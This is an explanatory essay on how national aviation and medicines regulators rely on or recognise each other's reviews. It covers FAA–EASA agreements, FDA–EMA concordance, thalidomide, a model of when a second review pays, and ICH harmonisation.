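# Reliance and mutual recognition among national safety regulators

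## What it means for one regulator to rely on another

Regulatory reliance means that one government's safety regulator uses another's review of a product when deciding whether to allow that product at home. It exists because companies sell aircraft, medicines and medical devices in many countries, while the power to approve them stays with each national government or, in Europe, partly with EU bodies. Regulators avoid repeating each other's work in several ways, from only sharing safety data to accepting a foreign approval outright.

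Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approves the design of a new airliner, the manufacturer must submit drawings, specifications, test reports and calculations. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, the manufacturer must also check that materials match the specifications, that parts match the drawings and that the factory builds the aircraft as designed. Ground tests come next, then flight tests, and the FAA can run any further test it needs. The FAA itself must then find that the design meets every applicable airworthiness rule, or makes up for any gap in an equivalent way, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. If it does, the FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design needs a separate certificate of airworthiness before it can fly internationally.

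Now suppose airlines in twenty countries want the aircraft. If every regulator started from scratch, the manufacturer would fly the test program twenty times for the same aircraft, and each government would need its own specialists in structures, engines and flight controls. A new cancer drug raises the same problem, with twenty teams reading the same trial results and manufacturing records.

US law lets the FAA rely on another country's review of an imported aircraft design. If the United States has an agreement with the country where the manufacturer designed the aircraft, that country can certify that it has examined and tested the aircraft and found that it meets US requirements. Alternatively, it can certify that the aircraft meets its own requirements plus any the FAA adds to reach the same level of safety. The FAA may then issue its own type certificate based on that statement. The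 applicant must still supply technical data and English-language manuals, but the standard list of flight tests no longer applies, which removes most of the repeated testing.

The FAA's closest counterpart is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It carries out design-approval duties on behalf of EU member states under an annex to the US–EU safety agreement published by the FAA. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the EU, and the European Commission authorizes them. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, writes guidance for medicines regulators but cannot authorize a medicine for sale in any country.

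### From sharing data to accepting decisions

Much of the vocabulary comes from WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021). WHO wrote it for medicines and medical devices, but most of the terms also apply to aircraft. In a separate manual on Covid-19 vaccines, WHO describes a scale from fully independent decisions ("no reliance") to mutual recognition ("full reliance"). Further along the scale, one regulator hands more work, and eventually more authority, to another.

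Regulators rely on each other least when they only exchange information. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community* on aviation safety, which EASA dates to May 2011, requires each side to give the other, on request, what its regulator knows about accidents and incidents, and each side then draws its own conclusions.

Harmonization means that regulators adopt the same technical requirements. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from IMDRF, a forum of medical device regulators, repeats WHO's definition, which centers on making the technical guidelines of several countries uniform. An old example comes from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, sets minimum airworthiness standards under the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention. But Article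 38, in the text the Philippine Judiciary keeps online, allows a state to depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference. Harmonization also doesn't transfer decisions from one regulator to another, so two regulators can apply an identical rule to the same wing and disagree about whether it passes.

In work-sharing, two or more regulators divide a review or carry it out jointly. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, for example, one audit of a manufacturer can satisfy the relevant requirements of every participating regulator. As IMDRF explains, the regulators jointly decide which organizations may carry out these audits and check those organizations every year.

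Reliance begins when a regulator gives significant weight to the assessment of another, called the reference regulator, in reaching its own decision. WHO adds the condition that the relying regulator "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for what it decides. Singapore has a shortened route of this kind for medical devices. The company shows that a regulator on Singapore's approved list has already cleared the device for essentially the same use, and it sends summarized technical documents instead of the full file. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority can still ask for more, and it makes the final decision.

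Recognition goes further, in that one regulator accepts another's decision without assessing the product itself. Recognition can be one-way. Mexico's health regulator, for example, recognizes marketing authorizations (permissions to sell a medicine) from certain foreign regulators without asking them to do the same. Recognition is mutual when both sides accept each other's decisions. The EU introduced a mutual recognition procedure for medicines among its member states in 1995. WHO warns that formal mutual agreements take considerable time and money to set up, because each side has to examine the other's system and establish that the two are equivalent.

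The steps in the list overlap. WHO treats recognition as a more formal kind of reliance and work-sharing as a form of mutual reliance. The most useful way to tell the steps apart in practice is to check whether the second regulator still assesses anything about the product itself.

WHO describes four levels of work that a relying regulator may still do for a medicine. At the lightest, the regulator only verifies "sameness", meaning that the product has the same composition, strength, manufacturing process and intended use as the one the reference regulator approved. At the second level, it also checks whether the foreign conclusions hold locally. A tablet that stays stable in a cool climate may not in a hot one, and local patients may have other illnesses or take other medicines alongside it. The third level is a shortened review of the underlying data using the foreign report, and the heaviest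 is a joint assessment. WHO wants the sameness check in every case, which makes sense because even a careful foreign review is no help if the company ships a different product.

### What a regulator can accept

A regulator can accept one piece of the work behind another regulator's approval without accepting the whole approval. Many existing arrangements cover individual pieces of work.

The smallest piece of work one regulator can accept from another is a test result. Europe's official medicines laboratories run a network that aims for members to accept each other's tests, so that a second laboratory need not repeat them. Inspections are a larger piece, and medicines regulators have shared the results of factory inspections for years. A regulator can accept a foreign inspector's report on a plant while still judging for itself the drug made there. Many regulators also accept a European certificate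 as proof of an active ingredient's quality, then concentrate on the rest of the application.

A finding of compliance is a regulator's conclusion that a product meets a particular rule, which may be another regulator's rule. Under the US–EU agreement, each side accepts the other's findings and approvals on terms set out in annexes. These can include findings that one side makes on the other's behalf against agreed standards. An FAA engineer could, for example, find that an American aircraft meets a European requirement. The agreement is explicit that accepting findings does not in itself mean accepting the other side's standards. The two rulebooks can therefore differ, as long as both sides know which rule the engineer checked.

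Full recognition means accepting another regulator's final decision, rather than only part of its work. Unlike a test result, that decision involves a judgment. To approve a cancer drug, for example, a regulator has to decide that the expected benefit justifies the side effects, and a country with different patients or different treatments available might reasonably weigh them differently.

### Why the importing regulator stays responsible

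Even a regulator that trusts a foreign review usually issues its own approval, partly because it is responsible for protecting its own public. WHO's *Good regulatory practices in the regulation of medical products* starts from the premise that protecting public health is a basic role of government, and that people who take medicines usually cannot judge their quality. Governments therefore give this task to a regulator. A foreign regulator has the same duty to its own public, and voters elsewhere have little power to hold it accountable for mistakes.

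After approval, the regulator must also collect reports of side effects, look for substandard products and inspect local factories. WHO lists these among the tasks that foreign authorities cannot take over. A regulator that no longer employed people who could judge a product would struggle to do any of them.

In the US–EU aviation agreement, for example, the two sides promise to accept each other's work but write the reservation into the same treaty. Each side keeps the right to set its own level of safety, and either can act at once against a danger, provided it informs the other within 15 days. If they cannot settle a dispute about particular findings, either may suspend acceptance of them on 30 days' notice, though findings and approvals made before the suspension stay valid.

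There are exceptions in some regional systems, including the EU's, where a central decision on a medicine can bind the member states. But such recognition usually requires binding law, so governments and legislatures, rather than the regulator alone, normally decide whether to give up the power.

### Article 33 and the difference between flying in and importing

Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, every member country must accept a certificate of airworthiness from an aircraft's country of registry, as long as the rules behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. This resembles mutual recognition on a world scale. Without some such rule, an airliner might need a separate certificate for each country it crosses.

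Article 33 obliges a country to let a foreign aircraft visit, but not to approve the foreign design for its own fleet. Suppose a German-registered aircraft lands in New York. Germany has certified that individual aircraft, and the United States has to accept the certificate. If a US airline then buys the aircraft and registers it at home, the United States becomes the country of registry, and under Article 31 it must issue a certificate of airworthiness or validate an existing one. Whether the design, which is covered by a type certificate, is acceptable for import depends on US law and any agreement between the two sides.

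A 1979 crash tested how far the obligation goes. On May 25, an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine on takeoff from Chicago and crashed, killing all 271 people on board. The FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate on June 6 and banned foreign-registered DC-10s from US airspace the same day. European regulators had also suspended their certificates, but by June 19 they had agreed on a special inspection program and begun returning the aircraft to service. The United States kept its ban until July 13.

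Foreign airlines sued, and in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981) the D.C. Circuit ruled that the ban had broken Article 33. The FAA could reject the European certificates only if the countries that issued them had failed to observe the minimum standards, and it had never claimed that they had. A regulator with serious doubts about a design therefore had to defer to other countries' judgment about their own aircraft, even inside its own airspace. This is a strong form of recognition, and it rested on very broad international standards.

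### What regulators hope to gain, and what they fear

Supporters say reliance saves time and money and makes better use of scarce experts. WHO expects it to shorten reviews and free staff for work that nobody abroad can do for them. Some regulators use it to get expertise they lack entirely. One stated aim of the agreement between the US and the EU is to reduce the economic burden that "redundant regulatory oversight" places on industry, and IMDRF specifically mentions the benefit to small and medium-sized manufacturers.

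The expected benefits of reliance are partly hopes. WHO encourages regulators to measure the effects themselves, such as costs saved or how soon products reach the market. It also says reliance costs money at the start. A regulator may have to change its laws, train its reviewers and run parallel reviews with a partner before it trusts the partner's work. The case for reliance still seems easy to make for a small agency that has no specialist to assess a particular drug. The case is less obvious for a large agency that already has the specialists and would be giving up a check it can afford.

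The main fear is that one regulator's mistake spreads to everyone who relied on it. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, made that fear concrete in aviation. Long chains of reliance increase the risk. WHO recommends relying on the original assessment but accepts that a regulator will sometimes rely on a decision that was itself based on reliance. A product could then have ten national approvals even though only one team had studied the full data, and a company or patient counting the approvals could not easily tell.

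In the DC-10 case, the US government argued that the European certificates depended in this way on the American type certificate, so suspending the American certificate removed the basis for the European ones. The D.C. Circuit declined to rule on the argument because nothing in the record showed that the European certificates depended on the American one. The British regulator had used the FAA's certification as "a useful basis" but had asked for further proof in several areas, including metal fatigue, and had used fatigue test data from the manufacturer that the FAA had not required. The FAA called this sort of independent judgment "considerably risky", but it allowed Britain to decide about its own DC-10s while the American certificate was still suspended.

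## What a second review adds

The British regulator's extra work on the DC-10 took engineers, fatigue data and time, and a regulator can't know beforehand whether it will find anything. A simple model with invented numbers shows what the value of such work depends on.

Suppose manufacturers submit 1,000 designs and 20 of them have a serious defect. The first regulator misses 10 percent of the defective designs, so 2 pass. A second, equally skilled regulator then reviews all 1,000. If it uses independent methods, it catches 90 percent of the remaining 2, or 1.8 on average. If it works from the same file and shares the first regulator's assumptions, it might miss 80 percent of what the first one missed and catch only 0.4 on average.

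### When repeating a review pays

For a single design, three probabilities matter: that the design has a serious defect (0.02), that the first regulator misses it (0.1), and that the second catches what the first missed (0.9 or 0.2). Multiplied together, they give the chance that the second review stops a dangerous product that would otherwise have passed. Multiplying again by the harm such a product would do gives the expected benefit. Against this stand the cost of the review and the harm it does by holding up good products or wrongly refusing them. Repeating a review therefore pays only when:

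(defect rate) × (first reviewer's miss rate) × (chance the second catches what the first missed) × (harm) > (cost of review) + (harm of delay and wrongful refusal)

With independent methods, the three probabilities multiply to 0.0018, or one defect caught for every 556 reviews. If each review costs $1 million, including delay, the reviews are worthwhile only if a defect would cause more than $556 million in harm. With shared assumptions, that threshold rises to $2.5 billion.

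The third probability is easy to overestimate because it applies only to defects that a competent reviewer has already missed. Those are probably the hard ones, so the second regulator is probably less likely to find them than its general skill would suggest.

Wrongful refusals can also outnumber correct ones, because most designs are sound. If the second regulator wrongly refuses 1 percent of the 980 sound designs, it blocks about 10 good products while stopping fewer than 2 bad ones.

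All this favors selective review. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 designs are novel, and those 100 contain 15 of the 20 defects. The table compares the options.

| Which designs the second regulator reviews | Its methods | Average number of defects it catches | Reviews per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Independent | 1.8 | 556 |
| All 1,000 | Shared assumptions | 0.4 | 2,500 |
| The 100 novel ones | Independent | 1.35 | 74 |
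| The other 900 | Independent | 0.45 | 2,000 |

Giving a second review to only the risky tenth of designs yields three-quarters of the benefit of reviewing them all. The real advantage may be larger, since the first regulator is also more likely to make a mistake on an unfamiliar design. But someone has to identify the risky designs in advance, and a defect in a design that everyone considers routine gets no second review. The FAA and EASA have written rules for choosing which designs to review again.

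### Why separate reviewers make the same mistakes

The gap between 1.8 and 0.4 comes entirely from the assumption about independence. The best-known test of that assumption comes from software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

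Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. The researchers then ran them all on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

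Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. These shared faults turned up at both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked up bad habits from the same teachers. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases once the computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees.

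Knight and Leveson offer two explanations for shared mistakes that also apply to regulators. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes on the same parts. Or ordinary testing may remove random slips and leave the misconceptions that many people share. A manufacturer's own tests and the first regulator's review would filter out the same kind of slips in an aircraft or a drug, so the remaining mistakes would be ones a second reviewer is also likely to make.

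The experiment covered one problem and short programs, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The argument has become topical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

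In the same data, a second program was still very useful. Going by the published counts, when one randomly chosen program failed, another failed on the same case only about 2 percent of the time, though a single poor program accounts for about half of all the failures. The 2 percent rate is still far higher than independence would predict. Regulators probably do worse, because they share more than a specification. They often read the same test reports from the same manufacturer, and their specialists have similar training. EASA, for example, also missed the flaw behind the 737 MAX crashes.

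A separate team does not always bring a different view, so engineers sometimes take steps to ensure one. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines of all three engines without the seals that prevent leaks, so having three engines gave no protection against the mistake. Airlines that want to fly twin-engine aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. A second regulator can also bring a different view by asking for data that the first never saw, as the British did with the DC-10.

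### Whether extra checkers become careless

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for having two agencies do the same job, which governments usually regard as waste. His 1969 article opens with a flight he was on, when the airliner's rudder failed and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau thought public agencies needed the same kind of spare capacity. In a passage that Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) reproduces, he argues that adding backups one at a time makes a system's reliability grow geometrically. For example, if one regulator lets 10 percent of defects through, two would let through 1 percent and three would let through 0.1 percent, as long as each works independently.

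He also argued, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organization with the bare minimum of parts cannot detect its own errors. This argument does not depend on the arithmetic. If only one regulator reviews a drug, anything it misses will go unnoticed until patients are taking the drug.

Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, propose that independent experts first search a plan for the failures that could destroy it, and that managers then add backups at those points rather than duplicate everything. They accept that reliability is worth paying for only up to a point. Their proposal is close to selective review.

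Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, takes the opposite side in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks, he warned that adding guards could make the sites less safe, partly because any extra guard might be working for the attackers. His other two reasons apply more directly to regulators. People who share a task may each assume that somebody else will do it, which Sagan calls social shirking. And an organization that feels well protected may take more risks elsewhere. Similarly, a drug reviewer who knows that another agency will read the same file might review it a little less carefully.

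How much this matters depends on how much less hard each reviewer works when there is another. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn points out that Sagan had to assume the strength of the effect, because no public data exist. Sagan's model starts with one guard who is 75 percent effective and lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points each time another joins, so that six guards are useless. When Bunn instead assumed that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 5 percent of its current level, the force became almost perfectly effective. Even with Sagan's figures, two guards do better than one. Each is 60 percent effective, so together they stop about 84 percent of attacks if they fail independently.

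Shirking becomes more dangerous when regulators also share assumptions. Suppose that each of the two regulators relaxes and misses 20 percent of defects instead of 10. If they work independently, 0.8 of the 20 defective designs get past both, still fewer than the 2 that get past one careful regulator. If the second also misses 80 percent of what the first missed, 3.2 get past both, and the public would be safer with one careful regulator. Ghaffarzadegan found a similar pattern in *How a System Backfires*, which simulated Sagan's argument. Shirking by itself made the guard force inefficient. A common failure, in this case infiltration, made it backfire, and shirking made that worse.

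### How often the FDA and EMA disagree

Medicines offer a rough test of what a second review adds, because companies often submit the same drug to both the FDA and the EMA. Kashoki and colleagues (2020), a team from the two agencies, compared the agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. Citeline's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions* reports that the first decisions matched 91 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 98 percent after companies resubmitted applications or asked for decisions to be reconsidered.

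In most of the early splits, the FDA initially rejected the drug and later approved it. The trade body RAPS describes one opposite case, in which the FDA approved ixazomib, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, while the EMA initially rejected it but later reversed its decision. The agencies remained split on only two drugs, ataluren and corifollitropin alfa, which Europe approved and the United States did not.

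The agencies disagreed for two main reasons. Sometimes they looked at the same data and reached different conclusions about whether the drug worked. In other cases the company had given them different clinical data, so we can infer little about either reviewer's skill from those disagreements.

The 91 percent agreement rate is hard to interpret. Two agencies that each approved 90 percent of applications at random would agree 82 percent of the time. The agencies also talk to each other. The EMA says its working groups with the FDA do not make joint decisions but may be bringing their scientific approaches closer. Most importantly, agreement can mean that both agencies were right or that both missed the same thing. To find out what the second review added, researchers would have to follow the drugs for years and check whether those that only one agency refused turned out worse.

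Newer studies count more differences, but many of them have nothing to do with review. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) found that between 2013 and 2023 both agencies approved 347 new drugs, the FDA alone approved 185, and the EMA alone approved 42. Some of the 185 may never have been submitted to the EMA. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) examined this possibility for rare-disease drugs. Of 814 FDA approvals between 2011 and 2023, 271 had no European authorization by the end of 2023, and the EMA had refused only 9 of those. The paper concludes that in most cases the company never applied.

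Approval counts can also hide disagreement. *FDA first to global follow-on* (2026) examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through a fast route and other regulators approved later. In 19 of 28 cases, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis. A simple count would record these cases as agreement because both agencies approved the drugs, even though the EMA's review was more than a copy of the FDA's.

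Aviation regulators have also reached different conclusions from the same evidence. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, the FAA and its European counterpart at the time, the Joint Aviation Authorities, had identically worded rules on keeping backup wiring separate. Downer recounts that the Europeans interpreted "segregation" more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process. The aircraft ended up in two versions. The second review clearly added costs, but its benefit is hard to observe because it would be an accident that didn't happen.

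### Thalidomide and the cost of waiting

Thalidomide is the strongest case for an independent second review. The sedative was already on sale in dozens of countries when its American distributor, Merrell, applied to the FDA in 1960. West Germans were taking a million doses a day, and Merrell regarded American approval as a formality, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

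The application went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, who worked on it with a chemist and another pharmacologist. Approval was automatic if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, as Kelsey explained in remarks quoted by The Independent. But Kelsey noticed that the file offered testimonials instead of clinical data, and her team found it "incomplete in many respects", as quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Declaring the application incomplete restarted the 60-day period, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* Kelsey continued to ask for evidence as Merrell pressed her.

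Meanwhile the harm was emerging abroad. Smithsonian Magazine reports that between 1957 and 1962 the drug caused serious deformities in thousands of infants in Canada, Britain and West Germany. The United States had nothing on that scale. Kelsey's team only had to ask whether the company had shown the drug to be safe, without accepting foreign sales as proof, and could do this without knowing what thalidomide did to a fetus. A regulator that relied on other countries' approvals would have found dozens in the drug's favor.

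This is one case, and people remember it because the refusal turned out to be right. Refusals and delays that kept a useful drug from patients are much less well known. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found that Europe approved these drugs a median of about 12 months after the United States, and that the wait from application to approval was more than twice as long in Europe. Yet in every decision after the one on the drug bevacizumab, the two agencies reached the same or a very similar result. For those drugs, the European review delayed access considerably but had little effect on what patients could eventually get.

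Duplication accounts for only part of the 12 months. The EMA could shorten its own review by using its fast-track programs more often, as the breast cancer study recommends. Agreeing with another regulator also doesn't save time by itself. In the study of fast-tracked cancer drugs, Australia's regulator took a median of 394 days when its approval fully matched the FDA's and 382 days when it did not. An earlier review saves a regulator time only if the regulator uses it to skip some of its own work.

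Delay also does more harm with some products than with others. Patients waiting another year for thalidomide could take a different sedative, but a patient with advanced breast cancer may not live another year. A second review of a cancer drug therefore has to be much more likely to find a problem to justify the delay.

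## Common standards and a common application file for medicines

A regulator can safely skip work that another has done only if both review much the same evidence. In the 1980s they often didn't, because a company that wanted to sell a drug in Europe, Japan and the United States had to follow different rules in each on which tests to run and how to write up the results.

Since 1990 regulators and drug companies have worked to remove these differences through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It writes technical guidelines on how companies should test, manufacture and monitor medicines, but it doesn't review or approve any drug.

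### From three regions to a global association

The European Community began harmonizing medicines rules among its own members in the 1980s, as part of building a single market. Vamvakas's *EU Perspective on ICH* traces the plan to include Japan and the United States to a WHO conference of regulators in Paris in 1989. In April 1990 EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, hosted the founding meeting of ICH in Brussels. The six founding parties were a regulator and an industry association from each of the three regions. The regulators were the European Commission, the FDA and Japan's health ministry.

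For 25 years ICH was a conference with no legal status. Its steering committee agreed in 2012 to give regulators the final say on adopting guidelines, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). According to EFPIA's *ICH opens up for the world* (2015), broader reform took three years of discussion, and most of the other parties were at first reluctant "to change a winning formula".

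On October 23, 2015, ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law. At the time, as Brennan (2015) reported in *ICH Makes Organizational Changes*, its regulators came only from the EU, Japan, the United States, Canada and Switzerland. Regulators from anywhere can now apply to become full members. An Assembly makes the main decisions, by consensus if possible. Otherwise it can vote, but only regulators may vote on a guideline.

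Industry remained part of ICH, and six of its 18 members in 2021 were industry associations. The three associations that helped found ICH also sit on its Management Committee, which oversees the budget and recommends new topics, according to a directory of health organizations from the Graduate Institute (2019), a Geneva university.

ICH has grown quickly since the reform, from 8 members and 2 observers in 2015 to 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026. The 2026 figures come from *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026), a notice from Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator. Swissmedic also reports that Nigeria and South Africa became members in November 2025.

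### How a guideline becomes a national requirement

ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, E6, covers how to run a clinical trial so that participants are protected and the results can be trusted. Its topics include informed consent, monitoring and record-keeping. ICH adopted the first version in 1996. The third version, E6(R3), shows how the procedure works and where industry takes part.

Any member or observer can propose a topic. The Management Committee ranks the proposals, and the Assembly decides which to take up. A small group then writes a concept paper on the problem and a business plan on the costs and benefits of harmonizing. For E6(R3), ICH published a first paper on the need for "renovation" in 2017 and endorsed the concept paper in November 2019. Trials were using new sources of data and more digital tools, and ICH wanted sponsors to concentrate on what mattered most to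 participants' safety and the reliability of the results.

At Step 1, experts from regulators and industry write a draft together. IFPMA, the global drug industry federation, attends the Assembly without a vote but can appoint one expert and one alternate to each working group (IFPMA, 2024). An FDA official led the E6(R3) group, an EMA official made sure it followed the procedure, and six academics advised it. The group published draft principles early, in April 2021, and more than 5,500 people joined two webinars about the revision in May.

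In Step 2, all ICH members, including the industry associations, should first reach consensus on the technical text. The regulators alone then adopt it as a draft guideline for public consultation.

At Step 3, each regulator consults the public under its own rules. This is the main chance for companies outside the ICH process to comment, usually through an industry association, as ISPE's *ICH Quality Guidelines* explains. ICH had planned to consult on E6(R3) in 2022, but the draft did not appear until May 2023.

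At Step 4, the regulators alone adopt the final text. They adopted the E6(R3) principles and an annex on conventional trials in January 2025, according to GMP Publishing. A second annex followed in June 2026. It covers trials that collect data from a wider range of sources, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*. Such trials include decentralized trials, where patients can take part from home, and pragmatic trials, which run under ordinary care.

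Step 5 happens country by country. The EU put the principles and first annex into effect in July 2025. The FDA published them that September as guidance, which is not legally binding in the United States. Regulators can refer directly to the ICH text or translate it, but ICH expects them not to add or drop requirements.

Industry therefore can't outvote the regulators, but it has more influence than the voting rules give it, because company experts help write the text and their associations are asked to agree to it before the regulators vote alone. The procedure is also slow. More than five years passed between the E6(R3) concept paper and the first final text. In ICH's own history, the EMA's Agnès Saint Raymond accepts that such timelines don't suit a public health emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators agreed on some of their requirements for trials and vaccines through a less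 formal coalition without industry members.

A regulator may also announce that it has implemented a guideline and then not follow it. ICH hired the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a research group, to compare what regulators reported with what companies experienced. About 30 companies took part in each round. The two accounts mostly agreed, but the companies were reporting their perceptions, and nobody audited the regulators' files.

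### The Common Technical Document

In addition to agreeing on the tests, ICH agreed in 2000 on how companies should present the results. Its Common Technical Document (CTD) is a standard layout for an application to sell a medicine. It has five modules, and only the first differs by region.

| Module | What the company puts in it | Who sets the format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administrative papers, such as application forms and the proposed label | Each country or region |
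| 2 | Overviews and summaries of the evidence in Modules 3 to 5 | ICH |
| 3 | Quality: the drug's chemistry, how the company makes it and how it controls each batch | ICH |
| 4 | Reports of laboratory and animal studies | ICH |
| 5 | Reports of studies in people | ICH |

Suppose a company applies to sell the same tablet in Canada and Singapore. It writes a separate Module 1 for each, because the two countries have different forms and labelling rules, but it can reuse most of the rest. If the Canadian regulator questions an impurity in its report, a reviewer in Singapore can find the relevant data under the same heading in Singapore's copy of the file. The reviewer can also do much of WHO's "sameness" check by comparing the two versions of Module 3. Several of the shortened reviews that medicines regulators offer depend on a common file like this.

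ICH also maintains a common medical dictionary, MedDRA, in which each term has a number that stays the same in every language, so a Japanese report of a side effect and a Spanish one can be counted together. More than 9,000 organizations in 141 countries use MedDRA, according to GMP Publishing.

Common standards and a common file do not commit two regulators to the same decision. The CTD sets where evidence goes in an application, and other guidelines influence which studies a company runs, but each regulator still judges whether the benefits justify the risks. The FDA and the EMA both accept the format but reached opposite conclusions about ataluren. Patrícia Tagliari, a former ICH representative of Brazil's regulator, suggested in 2021 that ICH could do more on reliance among its members, though this might require changes in how it operates. The common file makes it easier for one regulator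 to rely on another, but does not require it to.

The common file can also make a second review less independent. Two regulators who start from Module 2 start from the same summary, written by the company. If a guideline leaves out a useful test, every regulator that follows it may lack the result. Regulators can keep some independence by doing different work on the same evidence. The FDA, for instance, asks for data on individual patients and reruns the company's analyses.

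### When a foreign trial is good enough

A stability test gives much the same result in any competent laboratory, but the results of a clinical trial may depend on where it is run, because patients and medical care differ from place to place. Before the late 1990s, Japan generally expected companies to repeat clinical trials in Japanese patients, even when they had already run large trials abroad.

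ICH addressed the problem in its 1998 guideline E5, *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data*. The guideline's "ethnic factors" include both intrinsic characteristics of the patient, such as genes, body weight and kidney function, and extrinsic factors, such as diet, climate and medical practice.

Under E5, a regulator first checks whether the foreign trials meet its own standards for design and quality. It then considers how sensitive the drug is likely to be to ethnic factors. A drug is more likely to be sensitive if the gap between a useful dose and a harmful one is narrow, or if the body breaks it down mainly through one enzyme that varies between populations. If the regulator still has doubts, it can ask for a bridging study, a limited study in local patients that tests whether the foreign results apply to them. The study might measure drug levels in the blood or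 compare several doses. If the local results resemble the foreign ones, the regulator can use the foreign trials without requiring the company to repeat them all.

More recently, the FDA asked for more than a bridging study for sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that the Chinese company Innovent had developed and Eli Lilly hoped to sell in the United States. Their application relied mainly on ORIENT-11, a trial of 397 patients, all in China. Adding sintilimab to chemotherapy had lengthened the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died, from about five months to about nine.

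In February 2022, the FDA's outside cancer advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should first run another trial applicable to American patients and medical practice. The next month, the FDA declined to approve the drug. Lilly said the agency had recommended a multi-regional trial comparing sintilimab with standard treatment and measuring how long patients lived.

Besides biology, the comparison treatment was a problem. ORIENT-11 had compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, while many American patients were already getting a similar immunotherapy with their chemotherapy. A bridging study might have shown that the drug behaves the same way in Chinese and American patients, but not that it worked as well as what American doctors were already prescribing.

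Companies can avoid some of these disputes by running trials in several regions from the start. ICH's 2017 guideline E17 covers these multi-regional trials, which follow one protocol everywhere and produce one main result. The company considers in advance which ethnic factors might matter, decides how many patients to enroll in each region and plans how to check whether results are consistent across regions. It can group regions where patients and medical practice are similar.

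E17 does not expect each region to prove separately that the drug works, because one region's share of the patients may be too small to show it. For example, a drug might help 60 percent of patients in every country, compared with 45 percent on placebo. If a company enrolls 100 patients in each of ten countries and gives half of them the drug, the full trial of 1,000 patients measures the 15-point benefit to within about 6 points either way. In a single country, the margin is about 19 points. There is roughly an even chance that, purely by luck, the placebo will appear to do at least as well as the drug in one or more of the ten countries.

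The regulator in the country with the bad result would then have to decide whether it was due to chance. Asking for another local trial could delay a drug that works, but ignoring the result could mean missing a real difference. With a common design, regulators in all ten countries work from the same numbers, though they may weigh them differently.

### What common standards have saved

The clearest estimates concern animal testing. To test whether a drug causes cancer, companies had typically treated at least 500 ordinary mice for two years. ICH allowed a six-month test in genetically modified mice as an alternative, and scientists writing in ICH's history estimate that this reduced the number of animals by more than half. They also report that ICH shortened long-term toxicity studies in non-rodents, such as dogs, from 12 months to nine. ICH also recognized that data on the effects of a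 single large dose in two species had no regulatory value.

These figures compare one study design with another. To find the total saving, researchers would need to know how many companies switched to the smaller tests, how many would have switched without ICH, and how many extra studies regulators still requested.

Evidence on savings of time and money is weaker. Thomas Cueni, then head of IFPMA, wrote in the same publication that harmonization had saved both and increased access to medicines. Toshiyoshi Tominaga, a former ICH representative from Japan, said that a company could now use one set of data to get approval from several regulators. Both claims are plausible, and the second follows almost directly from how the system works. But neither man compared drugs developed under common guidelines with similar drugs developed without them. Such a comparison would be hard to make because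 computers, trial methods and regulators all changed over the same 30 years.

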